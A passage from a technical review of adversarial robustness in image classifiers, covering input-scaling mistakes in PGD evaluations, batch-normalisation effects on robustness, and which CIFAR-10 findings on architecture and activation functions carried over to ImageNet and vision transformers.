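DAJAT's robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher than the baseline's at 110 epochs and 1.1 points higher at 200. Training the baseline for 200 epochs instead of 110 raises robust accuracy as much as switching to DAJAT does, though DAJAT still has 4 points more clean accuracy.

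## Input scaling and batch normalisation

Anyone comparing defences must also keep two operations the same, both of which are called normalisation. Input scaling shifts and rescales an image's colour values before they enter the network. Batch normalisation does something similar to the activations inside it. A mistake with either can change the measured robust accuracy even if the defence is unchanged.

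### An attack in the wrong units

Most training code divides the colour values by 255, subtracts their mean over the training set and divides by their standard deviation. For CIFAR-10's red channel, the mean is about 0.49 and the standard deviation about 0.247 (the other two channels differ slightly). Everything in the attack then has to use the same units:

| Quantity | In levels from 0 to 255 | Divided by 255 | After full scaling |
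|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | −1.98 |
| White | 255 | 1 | 2.06 |
| Budget ε | 8 | 0.031 | 0.127 |
| Step size | 2 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

An easy mistake is to scale the images while loading them and then attack the scaled images with ε = 8/255. Each scaled value can then change by 0.031, which is 0.031 × 0.247 = 0.0077 of the original range, or about 2 levels instead of 8. The mistake is hard to notice because the attack still lowers accuracy, though by less than it should. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which scaling doesn't change. If adversarial training uses the same code, the network also trains against perturbations a quarter of the intended size, and its clean and robust accuracy both look unusually good.

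Correcting only ε doesn't fix the attack. If the step size stays at 2/255 in scaled units, each step moves a colour value by half a level, so seven steps cover about 3.5 of the 8 permitted levels.

Wrong clipping limits can cause the opposite error. If the attack clips scaled values to between 0 and 1, every red value below the mean becomes 125 and every value above 188 becomes 188. A black pixel then changes by 125 levels, and the network may fail simply because the image is ruined. (He and colleagues' original ResNet-20 only subtracted a mean, which moves the clipping limits but leaves the budget alone.)

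The remedy is to make scaling a fixed first layer of the model. The attack then works on values between 0 and 1, uses 8/255 and 2/255 directly, and clips to that range. Rakin and colleagues set up their ResNet-20 this way so that the attacker could perturb the natural image. Readers can also check the scaling without reading the code by converting the attacked images back to levels from 0 to 255 and measuring the largest change to any value. For PGD with a budget of 8, that change should be 8 in almost every image.

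Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, report results that are easy to misread for this reason. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD-20 at ε = 0.03. Because their scaled colour values ran from −2 to 2, this is only about 1.9/255, though it looks like the usual 8/255. An undefended eight-layer network kept 52.9% accuracy under this attack. If the result were read as one at 8/255, the network would seem more robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which kept 45.8% under PGD-20. At a true 8/255, the undefended ResNet-20 kept 0.0% even under PGD-7.

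In Galloway and colleagues' SVHN experiments, values ran from −1 to 1, so the same ε of 0.03 was about 3.8 levels. This small budget doesn't invalidate their comparisons, because they were comparing pairs of networks under identical attacks and did not intend a formal security evaluation. However, it does mean that their absolute figures shouldn't be compared with those from other papers.

### Training mode and test mode

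A batch-normalisation layer handles each channel separately. If $h$ is an activation in that channel, the layer computes

$$y = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}} + b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent.

In training mode, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Meanwhile the layer keeps a running average of the batch statistics:

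$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + m\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

The layer updates its running variance in the same way as its running mean, with a small $m$ such as 0.1. In test mode, it uses the stored values without updating them, so the output for each image does not depend on the other images in the batch. ResNet-20 has 688 normalised channels, so it stores 688 means and 688 variances, which gradient descent does not update.

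A network with batch normalisation is a different classifier in training mode than in test mode, even with identical weights. Suppose an attack raises one channel's activation by half a standard deviation in every image of a batch. In test mode the shift reaches the next layer, but in training mode the batch mean rises by the same amount, and subtracting it cancels the shift.

Evaluating a model in training mode may make it look more robust than the deployed model, which runs in test mode. Crafting adversarial images in training mode and then testing them in test mode is also unreliable. The attacker raises the total loss of the batch, but training mode subtracts the batch mean, which cancels any shift common to all the images. Such a shift has zero gradient, so the attack misses it even if it would work in test mode. In practice the cancellation is only partial, because images of different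 classes usually need different changes. In common software, the attack's forward passes in training mode also update the stored statistics, which changes the model being tested.

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), an MNIST network had 7% accuracy under an iterative attack when it used stored statistics and 69% when it used batch statistics. The paper's explanation is that the stored statistics describe clean images and are wrong for attacked ones. This may well be part of the reason, but a classifier that uses batch statistics is also a different target. An adaptive attacker would perturb the whole batch jointly, and a user who submits a single image has no batch to take statistics from.

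Pang and colleagues tested a narrower question, which mode to use when crafting the attacks for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues had used training mode, while the TRADES code used test mode. The table shows how switching from training mode to test mode changed the results, in percentage points:

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.96 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
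| SENet-18 | +1.91 | −0.11 | +0.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.95 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| GoogleNet | +1.29 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| DPN-26 | +0.89 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |

Clean accuracy rose on all six networks, while robust accuracy changed little, rising on some and falling on others. Pang and colleagues recommend test mode because in training mode the batch normalisation layers record statistics at every intermediate step of PGD, which blurs the stored values.

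With TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10, the switch raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.13 points at ε = 0.031 and lowered it by 0.03 points at ε = 8/255. The two budgets are almost identical, so the difference between these results is probably noise. These results don't show that the mode is harmless in an evaluation, because Pang and colleagues varied it only during training.

### Does batch normalisation make networks vulnerable?

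Galloway and colleagues claimed that batch normalisation itself reduces robustness. They chose VGG networks, plain stacks of convolutions without skip connections, because VGG was designed without batch normalisation and can train with or without it. They also trained a WideResNet with Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes all but one of the network's normalisation layers unnecessary. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) repeated the comparison on more networks in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*.

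All the networks below had ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Source | Budget in levels | Without batch normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | Galloway and colleagues | about 1.9 | 52.9% (87.9%) | 35.7% (88.7%) |
| VGG13 | Galloway and colleagues | about 1.9 | 40.3% (91.7%) | 28.5% (93.0%) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Galloway and colleagues | about 1.9 | 20.3% (94.6%) | 14.9% (95.9%) |
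| VGG16 | Benz and colleagues | 1 | 63.18% (91.89%) | 56.05% (93.70%) |
| ResNet-50 | Benz and colleagues | 1 | 49.33% (92.15%) | 36.37% (95.60%) |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack every time. Benz and colleagues explain this by dividing the features a network learns into robust and non-robust ones. Both kinds predict the label on clean images, but an attacker can reverse a non-robust feature within the perturbation budget.

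They built a dataset in which only non-robust features matched the labels. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never exceeded 10% accuracy on it, the level of random guessing, while one with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another dataset, robust features pointed to one class and non-robust features to a different one. The network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features about 80% of the time, then largely switched to the non-robust ones. The network without batch normalisation kept following the robust features.

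Batch normalisation lets a network train at a higher learning rate, but the learning rate alone doesn't explain the gap between VGG8 with and without batch normalisation. Galloway and colleagues found a gap of 17 points when they trained both versions at a rate of 0.01. The gap was still 15 points when they trained longer and raised the starting rate to 0.1 for the normalised version only. Using the same settings doesn't make the training equal, though, because batch normalisation cancels the effect of the overall size of the weights in the layer before it. The same learning rate and weight decay therefore act differently on the two versions. A stricter test would tune both settings separately for each.

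Clean accuracy is a harder objection to dismiss, because more accurate undefended networks were often less robust with or without batch normalisation. Going from 8 to 13 layers without it lowered accuracy under attack from 55.6% to 40.3%, about as much as adding it to the 8-layer network did. Matching the VGG networks by clean accuracy gives a mixed answer:

- At about 90.4% clean accuracy, VGG11 without batch normalisation kept 53.7% under attack and VGG8 with it kept 40.6%.
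- At 91 to 92%, VGG13 without it kept 40.3% and VGG11 with it kept 43.8%.

Two other experiments support the claim better. On MNIST, Galloway and colleagues added a single batch-normalisation layer to a small fully connected network. Clean accuracy stayed at about 97.9%, but accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% to 22.9%.

Benz and colleagues also tried layers that compute a mean and a variance for each image separately. Group normalisation divides the channels into groups and normalises within each. Layer normalisation puts all the channels in one group, and instance normalisation gives each channel its own. Here are their CIFAR-10 results under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, again with clean accuracy in brackets:

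| Normalisation | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% (91.9%) | 29.2% (92.2%) |
| Batch | 28.6% (93.7%) | 9.2% (95.6%) |
| Layer | 28.9% (92.5%) | 7.2% (90.4%) |
| Group | 26.7% (92.8%) | 6.4% (92.6%) |
| Instance | 13.4% (90.7%) | 10.8% (93.4%) |

On ResNet-50, group normalisation left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy under attack by 23 points. Layer normalisation lowered both accuracies. A simple exchange of robustness for clean accuracy can't explain either result. Neither layer mixes information from different images, so the loss of robustness isn't specific to batch normalisation.

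The choice of attack matters too, because normalisation changes the scale of a network's scores and gradients, and PGD might work less well on unnormalised networks even if they are no more robust. Galloway and colleagues tested this by transferring adversarial images between ImageNet networks. Unnormalised networks resisted images made on normalised networks better than normalised networks resisted images made on unnormalised ones. But Benz and colleagues found that images made on unnormalised networks transfer better in general, so the difference could arise because unnormalised networks are more robust or because normalised networks are poor sources of transfer attacks.

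Benz and colleagues' own results with the Carlini–Wagner loss are more convincing, because that loss doesn't have cross-entropy's vanishing gradients and still gave nearly the same gaps as PGD. Random noise, which doesn't use gradients, also hurt the normalised networks more on CIFAR-10, lowering VGG8's accuracy to 73% with batch normalisation and 79% without.

Batch normalisation probably makes ordinarily trained networks easier to fool with very small changes. This matters little for defences tested at 8/255, where undefended networks fail anyway. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on attacked images and found that batch normalisation did not affect its robust accuracy. They consider this reasonable because adversarial training discards non-robust features either way.

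Normalisation layers alone can provide only limited robustness. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarially fine-tuning only the batch-normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network made it somewhat robust. Training only those layers from scratch, with random convolutions, did not give meaningful robustness.

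### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet and stressed that each batch should contain both clean and attacked images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that using batch normalisation with such mixed batches could fail badly.

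Xie and Yuille hypothesise that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, so one set of statistics fits neither. As an invented example, suppose a channel's activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. After normalisation with these values, clean activations have mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.6, while attacked ones have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2. The next layer therefore still receives two different distributions. In their experiments, Xie and Yuille did find larger stored means and variances for attacked images.

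They tested the idea with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, using a budget of 16/255. The attack was targeted at a random wrong class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error and explains the high accuracies:

| Training images | Normalisation | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | Batch | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked | Batch | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
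| Clean and attacked | Separate batch layers, those for attacked images in use | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked | Group | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

The network trained on a mixture with ordinary batch normalisation has the highest accuracy of the four under PGD-10 but the lowest, by 17 points, under PGD-2000. When Xie and Yuille generated its training attacks with 10 steps instead of 30, it still scored 56.6% under PGD-10 but only 3.2% under PGD-2000. Most of its accuracy under PGD-10 therefore did not reflect real robustness. Changing only the normalisation removed the problem, which is strong evidence that the shared statistics caused it.

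The third row comes from a network with two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for each kind of image, and a single set of convolutions. When it used the layers for clean images, the same network had a clean accuracy of 79.3%, slightly better than a network with ordinary training.

The catch is that a model in use doesn't know which kind of image it has received. A white-box attacker could also target any detector that made the choice, by looking for images that fool the classifier and pass as clean. (The DAJAT method in the previous section avoids this difficulty, because every test image gets the same set of layers.)

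Xie and Yuille also found a mismatch between training and evaluation modes in the network trained only on attacked images. Late in training, batch variances still differed from the stored variances in some channels. Normalising with the stored statistics for the last 10 of 110 training epochs raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2%, with no extra computation.

These failures may not occur on CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille say that mixed training with batch normalisation can still produce robust networks on small datasets, including CIFAR-10, or with a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255. They suggest that clean and adversarial images differ less in these cases.

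Rakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-20 is worth checking because they gave clean and attacked images equal weight and tested it mainly with PGD-7. On ImageNet, an attack that short would have missed the problem entirely. Running PGD for several hundred steps on ResNet-20 takes little computation and would show whether accuracy under attack stays at 39.1%.

### Training without batch normalisation

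*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes all batch normalisation layers, which avoids the choice between two sets of them. Its method, NoFrost, uses an existing type of ResNet that standardises the weights of each layer instead of its activations. The weights are the same for every image, so normalisation doesn't mix statistics from clean and attacked images, and there is no separate test mode.

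They trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, weighting clean and attacked images equally. The last column combines two Auto-PGD attacks, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss, and omits the rest of AutoAttack.

| Network | Normalisation | Clean | PGD-20 | Two Auto-PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | Batch | 52.65% | 10.55% | 3.78% |
| ResNet-26 | Instance | 56.78% | 11.06% | – |
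| ResNet-26 | None (NoFrost) | 70.13% | 12.24% | 5.04% |
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| ResNet-50 | None (NoFrost) | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

The abstract gives the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD as 23.56%. The gain in clean accuracy is very large, leaving the ResNet-50 only 2 points below its clean accuracy with ordinary training. Three runs of the ResNet-26 differed by at most 0.1 points, so the random seed doesn't explain the results.

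Wang and colleagues also compared NoFrost with networks that have two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, blended in different proportions at test time. With only the clean-image layers, a ResNet-26 had 69.71% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. With 90% of the weight on the attacked-image layers, it had 57.08% and 6.27%. NoFrost had 70.13% and 6.34% from a single network, matching the clean accuracy of the first setting and the accuracy under attack of the second.

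The gain in robustness is less certain. On ResNet-50 it shrinks from 8.9 points under PGD-20 to 3.1 under the two Auto-PGD attacks. Wang and colleagues ran every white-box attack for only 20 steps, and Xie and Yuille's mixed network seemed robust until it was attacked for many more steps. Wang and colleagues' results show the same pattern as that network, with high clean accuracy but accuracy under attack that drops sharply as the attack improves.

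The two studies also differ in how batch normalisation failed. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, mixed training kept clean accuracy close to normal but lost robustness to long attacks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered clean accuracy on ResNet-50 by 17 points, even though a budget of 8/255 was supposed to be one of the easier cases. The networks, budgets and training attacks all differed, so it is unclear why the results did too.

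*DisCoPatch* (2025), a paper on detecting images unlike the training data, still uses the hypothesis that clean and adversarial samples have different distributions, and cites this difference as an obstacle to batch normalisation in adversarial settings.

Wang and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, so their results don't show whether removing batch normalisation would help a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues' results with a ResNet-18 suggest that removing it would make little difference to robust accuracy when training uses only attacked images. A benefit is more plausible with Rakin and colleagues' equal mix of clean and attacked images. Group normalisation would be the simplest replacement to try, because it needs no stored statistics and performed well in Xie and Yuille's mixed training.

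## Which findings held on ImageNet, in transformers and in larger models

A finding from CIFAR-10 can transfer to another dataset or architecture in three senses:

- The same method works, meaning that it still beats plain adversarial training.
- The ranking of methods stays the same, so the best method on CIFAR-10 is also the best elsewhere.
- The same settings, such as the weight decay or the number of attack steps, remain best.

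A method can transfer in the first sense and fail in the other two. Suppose method A gains 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet, while method B gains 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Both work on both datasets, but a researcher who chose A from the CIFAR-10 results would have the worse method for ImageNet. Most published evidence concerns the first sense, but choosing between defences by testing them on a small network relies on the second.

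### What changes with ImageNet

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 10% | 0.1% |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Longest permitted perturbation (ℓ2, values from 0 to 1) | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Typical small baseline | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
| Multiply-adds for one forward pass over the training set | 2 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

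The ImageNet budget is half as large per colour value as the CIFAR-10 budget, but it covers 49 times as many values. If an attacker changes all $n$ values by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.5 times as long on ImageNet. An untargeted attacker can also choose from 999 wrong labels instead of 9. Robust accuracies on the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and only differences between methods can show whether a finding transferred.

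One epoch of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes about 2,600 times as much arithmetic as one epoch of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, so researchers take shortcuts to reduce computation. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) estimated that their search for good settings would take 2,632 TPU hours on the full dataset, so they searched on 100 of the 1,000 classes. Others train with a single attack step. When a CIFAR-10 finding fails on ImageNet, the cause may therefore be these shortcuts rather than the images.

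### Adversarial training after a false start

The first large attempt at adversarial training, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, made ImageNet networks robust to single-step attacks. The paper reported that the training lowered clean accuracy, which it had not done in earlier networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Two years later, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training when a network's class scores (logits) for a clean image differ from its scores for the attacked version. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a targeted attack to reduce the defended network's accuracy to 0.6% under the threat model for which Kannan et al. had claimed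 robustness.

Xie and Yuille later retrained the method to find out what had gone wrong. The table compares it with training on attacked images alone, for a ResNet-152 and a targeted attack with a budget of 16/255:

| PGD steps in training | Logit pairing, PGD-10 | Logit pairing, PGD-2000 | Attacked images only, PGD-10 | Attacked images only, PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.6% | 0.3% | 54.0% | 35.9% |
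| 10 | 47.3% | 3.3% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 50.1% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 48.8% | 23.0% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

All four logit-pairing networks look about equally robust under PGD-10. Under PGD-2000, the one trained with five steps loses almost all its accuracy, while the networks trained only on attacked images keep most of theirs. The pairing penalty contributed little. It added 2.1 points to ordinary mixed training with 30 steps, but subtracted 3.0 points when clean and attacked images had separate batch-normalisation statistics.

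The main claim for logit pairing was about ImageNet from the start, so it is not an example of a CIFAR-10 success that failed to scale. Its evaluation was weak even though it used a large dataset.

Plain adversarial training did eventually work on ImageNet. These results are for AutoAttack at ε = 4/255:

| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2020 | 68 million | 68.46% | 38.14% |
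| XCiT-L12, a transformer | 2022 | 104 million | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| WideResNet-101-2, redesigned | 2023 | 104 million | 73.44% | 48.94% |

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones. By July 2026, it listed 30 robust ImageNet models, with robust accuracies from 26% to 64% and clean accuracies from 50% to 84%.

Robust models also lose clean accuracy on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* finds a substantial loss even when it compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues' three XCiT transformers lost between 7.7 and 8.9 points, with no sign that the largest lost least. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a ResNet-50 lost 7.1 points, but EfficientNet-L1, a very large convolutional network, lost only 1.9. It reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% accuracy under PGD-200, though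 the second figure would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

### Depth, width and resolution

As on CIFAR-10, larger networks are more robust on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille found that extra layers kept raising robust accuracy even at depths that nobody would normally use. They trained these networks only on attacked images, again with a targeted attack at 16/255:

| Network | Clean | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|
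| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

The paper's text gives 68.7% for the last clean accuracy. Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. In ordinary training, the same increase raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, with almost no gain beyond 200 layers.

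Clean accuracy rises by 5.1 points from the top of the table to the bottom, slightly more than robust accuracy does. The deeper networks are therefore better on both clean and attacked images, which fits Xie and Yuille's view that a ResNet-152 still underfits attacked images. The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain than the overall trend, because changing only the batch size changed the ResNet-152's accuracy by up to 1.4 points, more than some of those differences.

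Xie and colleagues enlarged a ResNet-50 in three ways, with the usual ReLU activation function and with a smoother one called SiLU. The table gives accuracy under PGD-200 at ε = 4/255:

| Change to ResNet-50 | With ReLU | With SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 42.3% |
| Three times as deep | 39.4% | 46.0% |
| Four times as wide | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| Images of 380×380 pixels instead of 224×224 | 36.9% | 44.1% |
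| All three | 46.3% | 51.2% |

Higher-resolution images increased robustness, although many researchers expected them to reduce it because they give the attacker more values to change. The network also trains on the larger attacked images and does more computation on each, and these benefits seem to outweigh the attacker's gain. Low resolution is therefore not obviously an advantage for CIFAR-10 networks.

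Results on whether depth or width helps more are less consistent. Depth helps more in this table. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that a WideResNet-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust than a shallower, wider WideResNet-28-20 that took about as long to train. In Rakin and colleagues' much smaller networks, however, width helped more reliably, and depth stopped helping after 32 layers. A rule about the balance between depth and width may reconcile these results.

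### Architecture rules tested on both datasets

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for design rules on ImageNet and then tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their first rule concerns the ratio of width to depth. For a network with $n$ stages, where stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks and $W_i$ channels in its 3×3 convolutions, they define

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

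and leave out the last stage, because earlier work had found that shrinking it improves robustness. A ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages. The ratios are 21.3, 32 and 42.7, with a mean of 32. After training many random designs with about the same number of parameters, Peng and colleagues found that the most robust ones had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. A ResNet-50 should therefore be deeper and narrower.

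The same formula gives 8 for ResNet-20, which is already inside the range. It may also explain why extra depth didn't help in Rakin and colleagues' experiments. Their ResNet-44 has a ratio of 3.4, below the range, while a ResNet-20 with 1.5 times the width has a ratio of 12. The wider network has a similar parameter count and was 1.2 points more robust, as the rule predicts. One pair of networks is weak support, particularly as the rule comes from networks about forty times larger.

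Peng and colleagues' other rules are to shrink the image more gradually in the first layers, add squeeze-and-excitation blocks, and replace ReLU with SiLU. The new width-to-depth ratio and these three changes, applied one after another to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a fast single-step training method, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.59% to 39.65%. The ratio added 3.28 points, the gradual shrinking 1.03, the squeeze-and-excitation blocks 1.53 and SiLU 3.22. The standard deviations over three training runs with three attacks each were at most 0.52 points, too small for chance to explain these gains.

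With standard adversarial training, the full set of rules had these effects under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Network | Original design | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 49.97% | 50.94% | +0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 48.45% | 51.96% | +3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50.19% | 52.13% | +1.94 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 44.14% | +9.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 39.78% | 46.26% | +6.48 |
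| ImageNet | WideResNet-101-2 | 42.00% | 48.94% | +6.94 |

The rules helped in every comparison, including nine more on CIFAR-10 with other training methods, training data or network sizes. They clearly transfer in the first sense, but the size of the benefit doesn't. For ResNet-50, the only architecture in both halves of the table, the gain is nine times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Better training data also shrinks the gain. With 50 million generated images, the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 gained only 0.38 points on CIFAR-10.

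The redesigned ResNet-50 gained 0.97 points on CIFAR-10 with one run per method, which is close to what the random seed can produce. A researcher who had tested it only on CIFAR-10 might have dropped it. Small testbeds can therefore lead researchers to reject good ideas as well as accept bad ones, and the rejected ideas rarely appear in published papers.

The effect of squeeze-and-excitation blocks on robustness reversed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Such a block averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network and uses the outputs to rescale the channels. Huang and colleagues had reported that adding these blocks reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that adding only these blocks to a ResNet-50 increased robustness by 2.05 points.

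They suspected that the value of $r$ explained the harm, because Huang and colleagues had used only $r = 16$, while their own networks used $r = 4$. When they trained a WideResNet with six values of $r$, smaller values gave more robustness. But the blocks became harmful only for $r$ above 32, so the choice of $r$ doesn't fully explain why Huang and colleagues found harm at 16.

### Activation functions

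An activation function transforms each number in a layer's output before it reaches the next layer. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU instead multiplies its input $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which makes its slope change smoothly.

Xie and colleagues argued that this jump weakens adversarial training because the method uses gradients twice, to attack the images and to update the weights. They tested each use separately in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The network always computed its outputs with ReLU, but some of its gradients came from a smooth approximation:

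| Where the smooth gradient is used | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attacking the training images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the same smooth function for the outputs as well gave 38.7%, and SiLU gave 42.3%. Unlike ReLU, SiLU can also output negative values, which might explain some of its gain. Xie and colleagues therefore built a function that is smooth but still zero for negative inputs, and it reached 40.3%. Smoothness seems to account for most of the gain.

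On CIFAR-10 the picture is less tidy. Here is what happened when researchers replaced ReLU with SiLU:

| Study | Dataset and network | Steps in the training attack | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | +9.3 |
| Peng and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | +3.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | +0.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 with 500,000 more photographs, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | +1.1 |
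| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | large loss |

SiLU was the best activation function in Gowal and colleagues' tests, but the order of the others changed when they added photographs. They concluded that ReLU remains a good choice. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, three smooth functions improved on ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but SiLU and ELU, which are also smooth, did significantly worse.

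The failure of SiLU on the ResNet-18 looks like a training problem, because the network's error on the training images was 4.1 points higher than with ReLU. Xie and colleagues point out that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to settings, and they did not search for better ones. Since SiLU helped on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and ten attack steps, the dataset alone can't explain the failure.

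The size of the ImageNet gain also depends on the baseline. Peng and colleagues' ReLU ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training kept 38.96% accuracy under PGD-100 at the same budget, 6 points more than Xie and colleagues' single-step baseline under PGD-200. If PGD has nearly converged by 100 steps, the longer attack explains little of that gap. Part of the 9.3-point gain may therefore come from smooth functions compensating for a weakness of single-step training.

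CIFAR-10 results were also inconsistent on whether extra learnable parameters in the activation function improve robustness. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier tests on CIFAR-10 found learnable versions of SiLU more robust than plain SiLU in a WideResNet-28-10 but less robust in a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, plain SiLU beat both learnable versions, though one of them by only 0.3 points.

### Single-step training and robust overfitting at scale

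Single-step training is more common on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because it needs relatively little computation, which Xie and colleagues put at about 1.5 times that of ordinary training. Their networks kept 33% to 42% accuracy under a 200-step attack, avoiding the total collapse that single-step training can cause on CIFAR-10. They used a random start and a step size equal to the perturbation budget, while Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with no random start or with a step size twice the budget. The smaller budget used on ImageNet may also help.

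As on CIFAR-10, single-step training produces less robust networks. Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 30.59% accuracy under PGD-10 when trained with their fast single-step method, and 38.96% under the stronger PGD-100 when trained with standard adversarial training. The fast method also has its own learning-rate schedule, so the number of attack steps in training may not explain the whole gap.

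A milder failure appeared in the largest network that Debenedetti and colleagues trained. XCiT is a type of vision transformer, and M12 and L12 are its medium and large versions:

| Attack at ε = 4/255 | M12, one-step training | L12, one-step training | L12, two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 51.50% | 52.22% | – |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 47.58% | 46.14% | – |
| AutoAttack | 45.24% | 43.78% | 47.60% |

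The large network was more accurate than the medium one under PGD-10 but less accurate under stronger attacks. Training it with one more attack step raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.8 points, so the number of attack steps that suits a medium network may be too few for a large one. Debenedetti and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy under FGSM, which can hide this kind of failure.

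There is less evidence that robust overfitting occurs on ImageNet. When Xie and colleagues trained their ReLU ResNet-50 for 200 epochs instead of 100, the training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.62 and robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Rice and colleagues' WideResNet similarly lost 8 points of robust accuracy late in training on CIFAR-10. But clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points on ImageNet and by only half a point in the CIFAR-10 run, so the longer ImageNet run may have gained clean accuracy at the expense of robust accuracy rather than overfitted. Robust accuracy on the training images would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Xie and colleagues don't report it.

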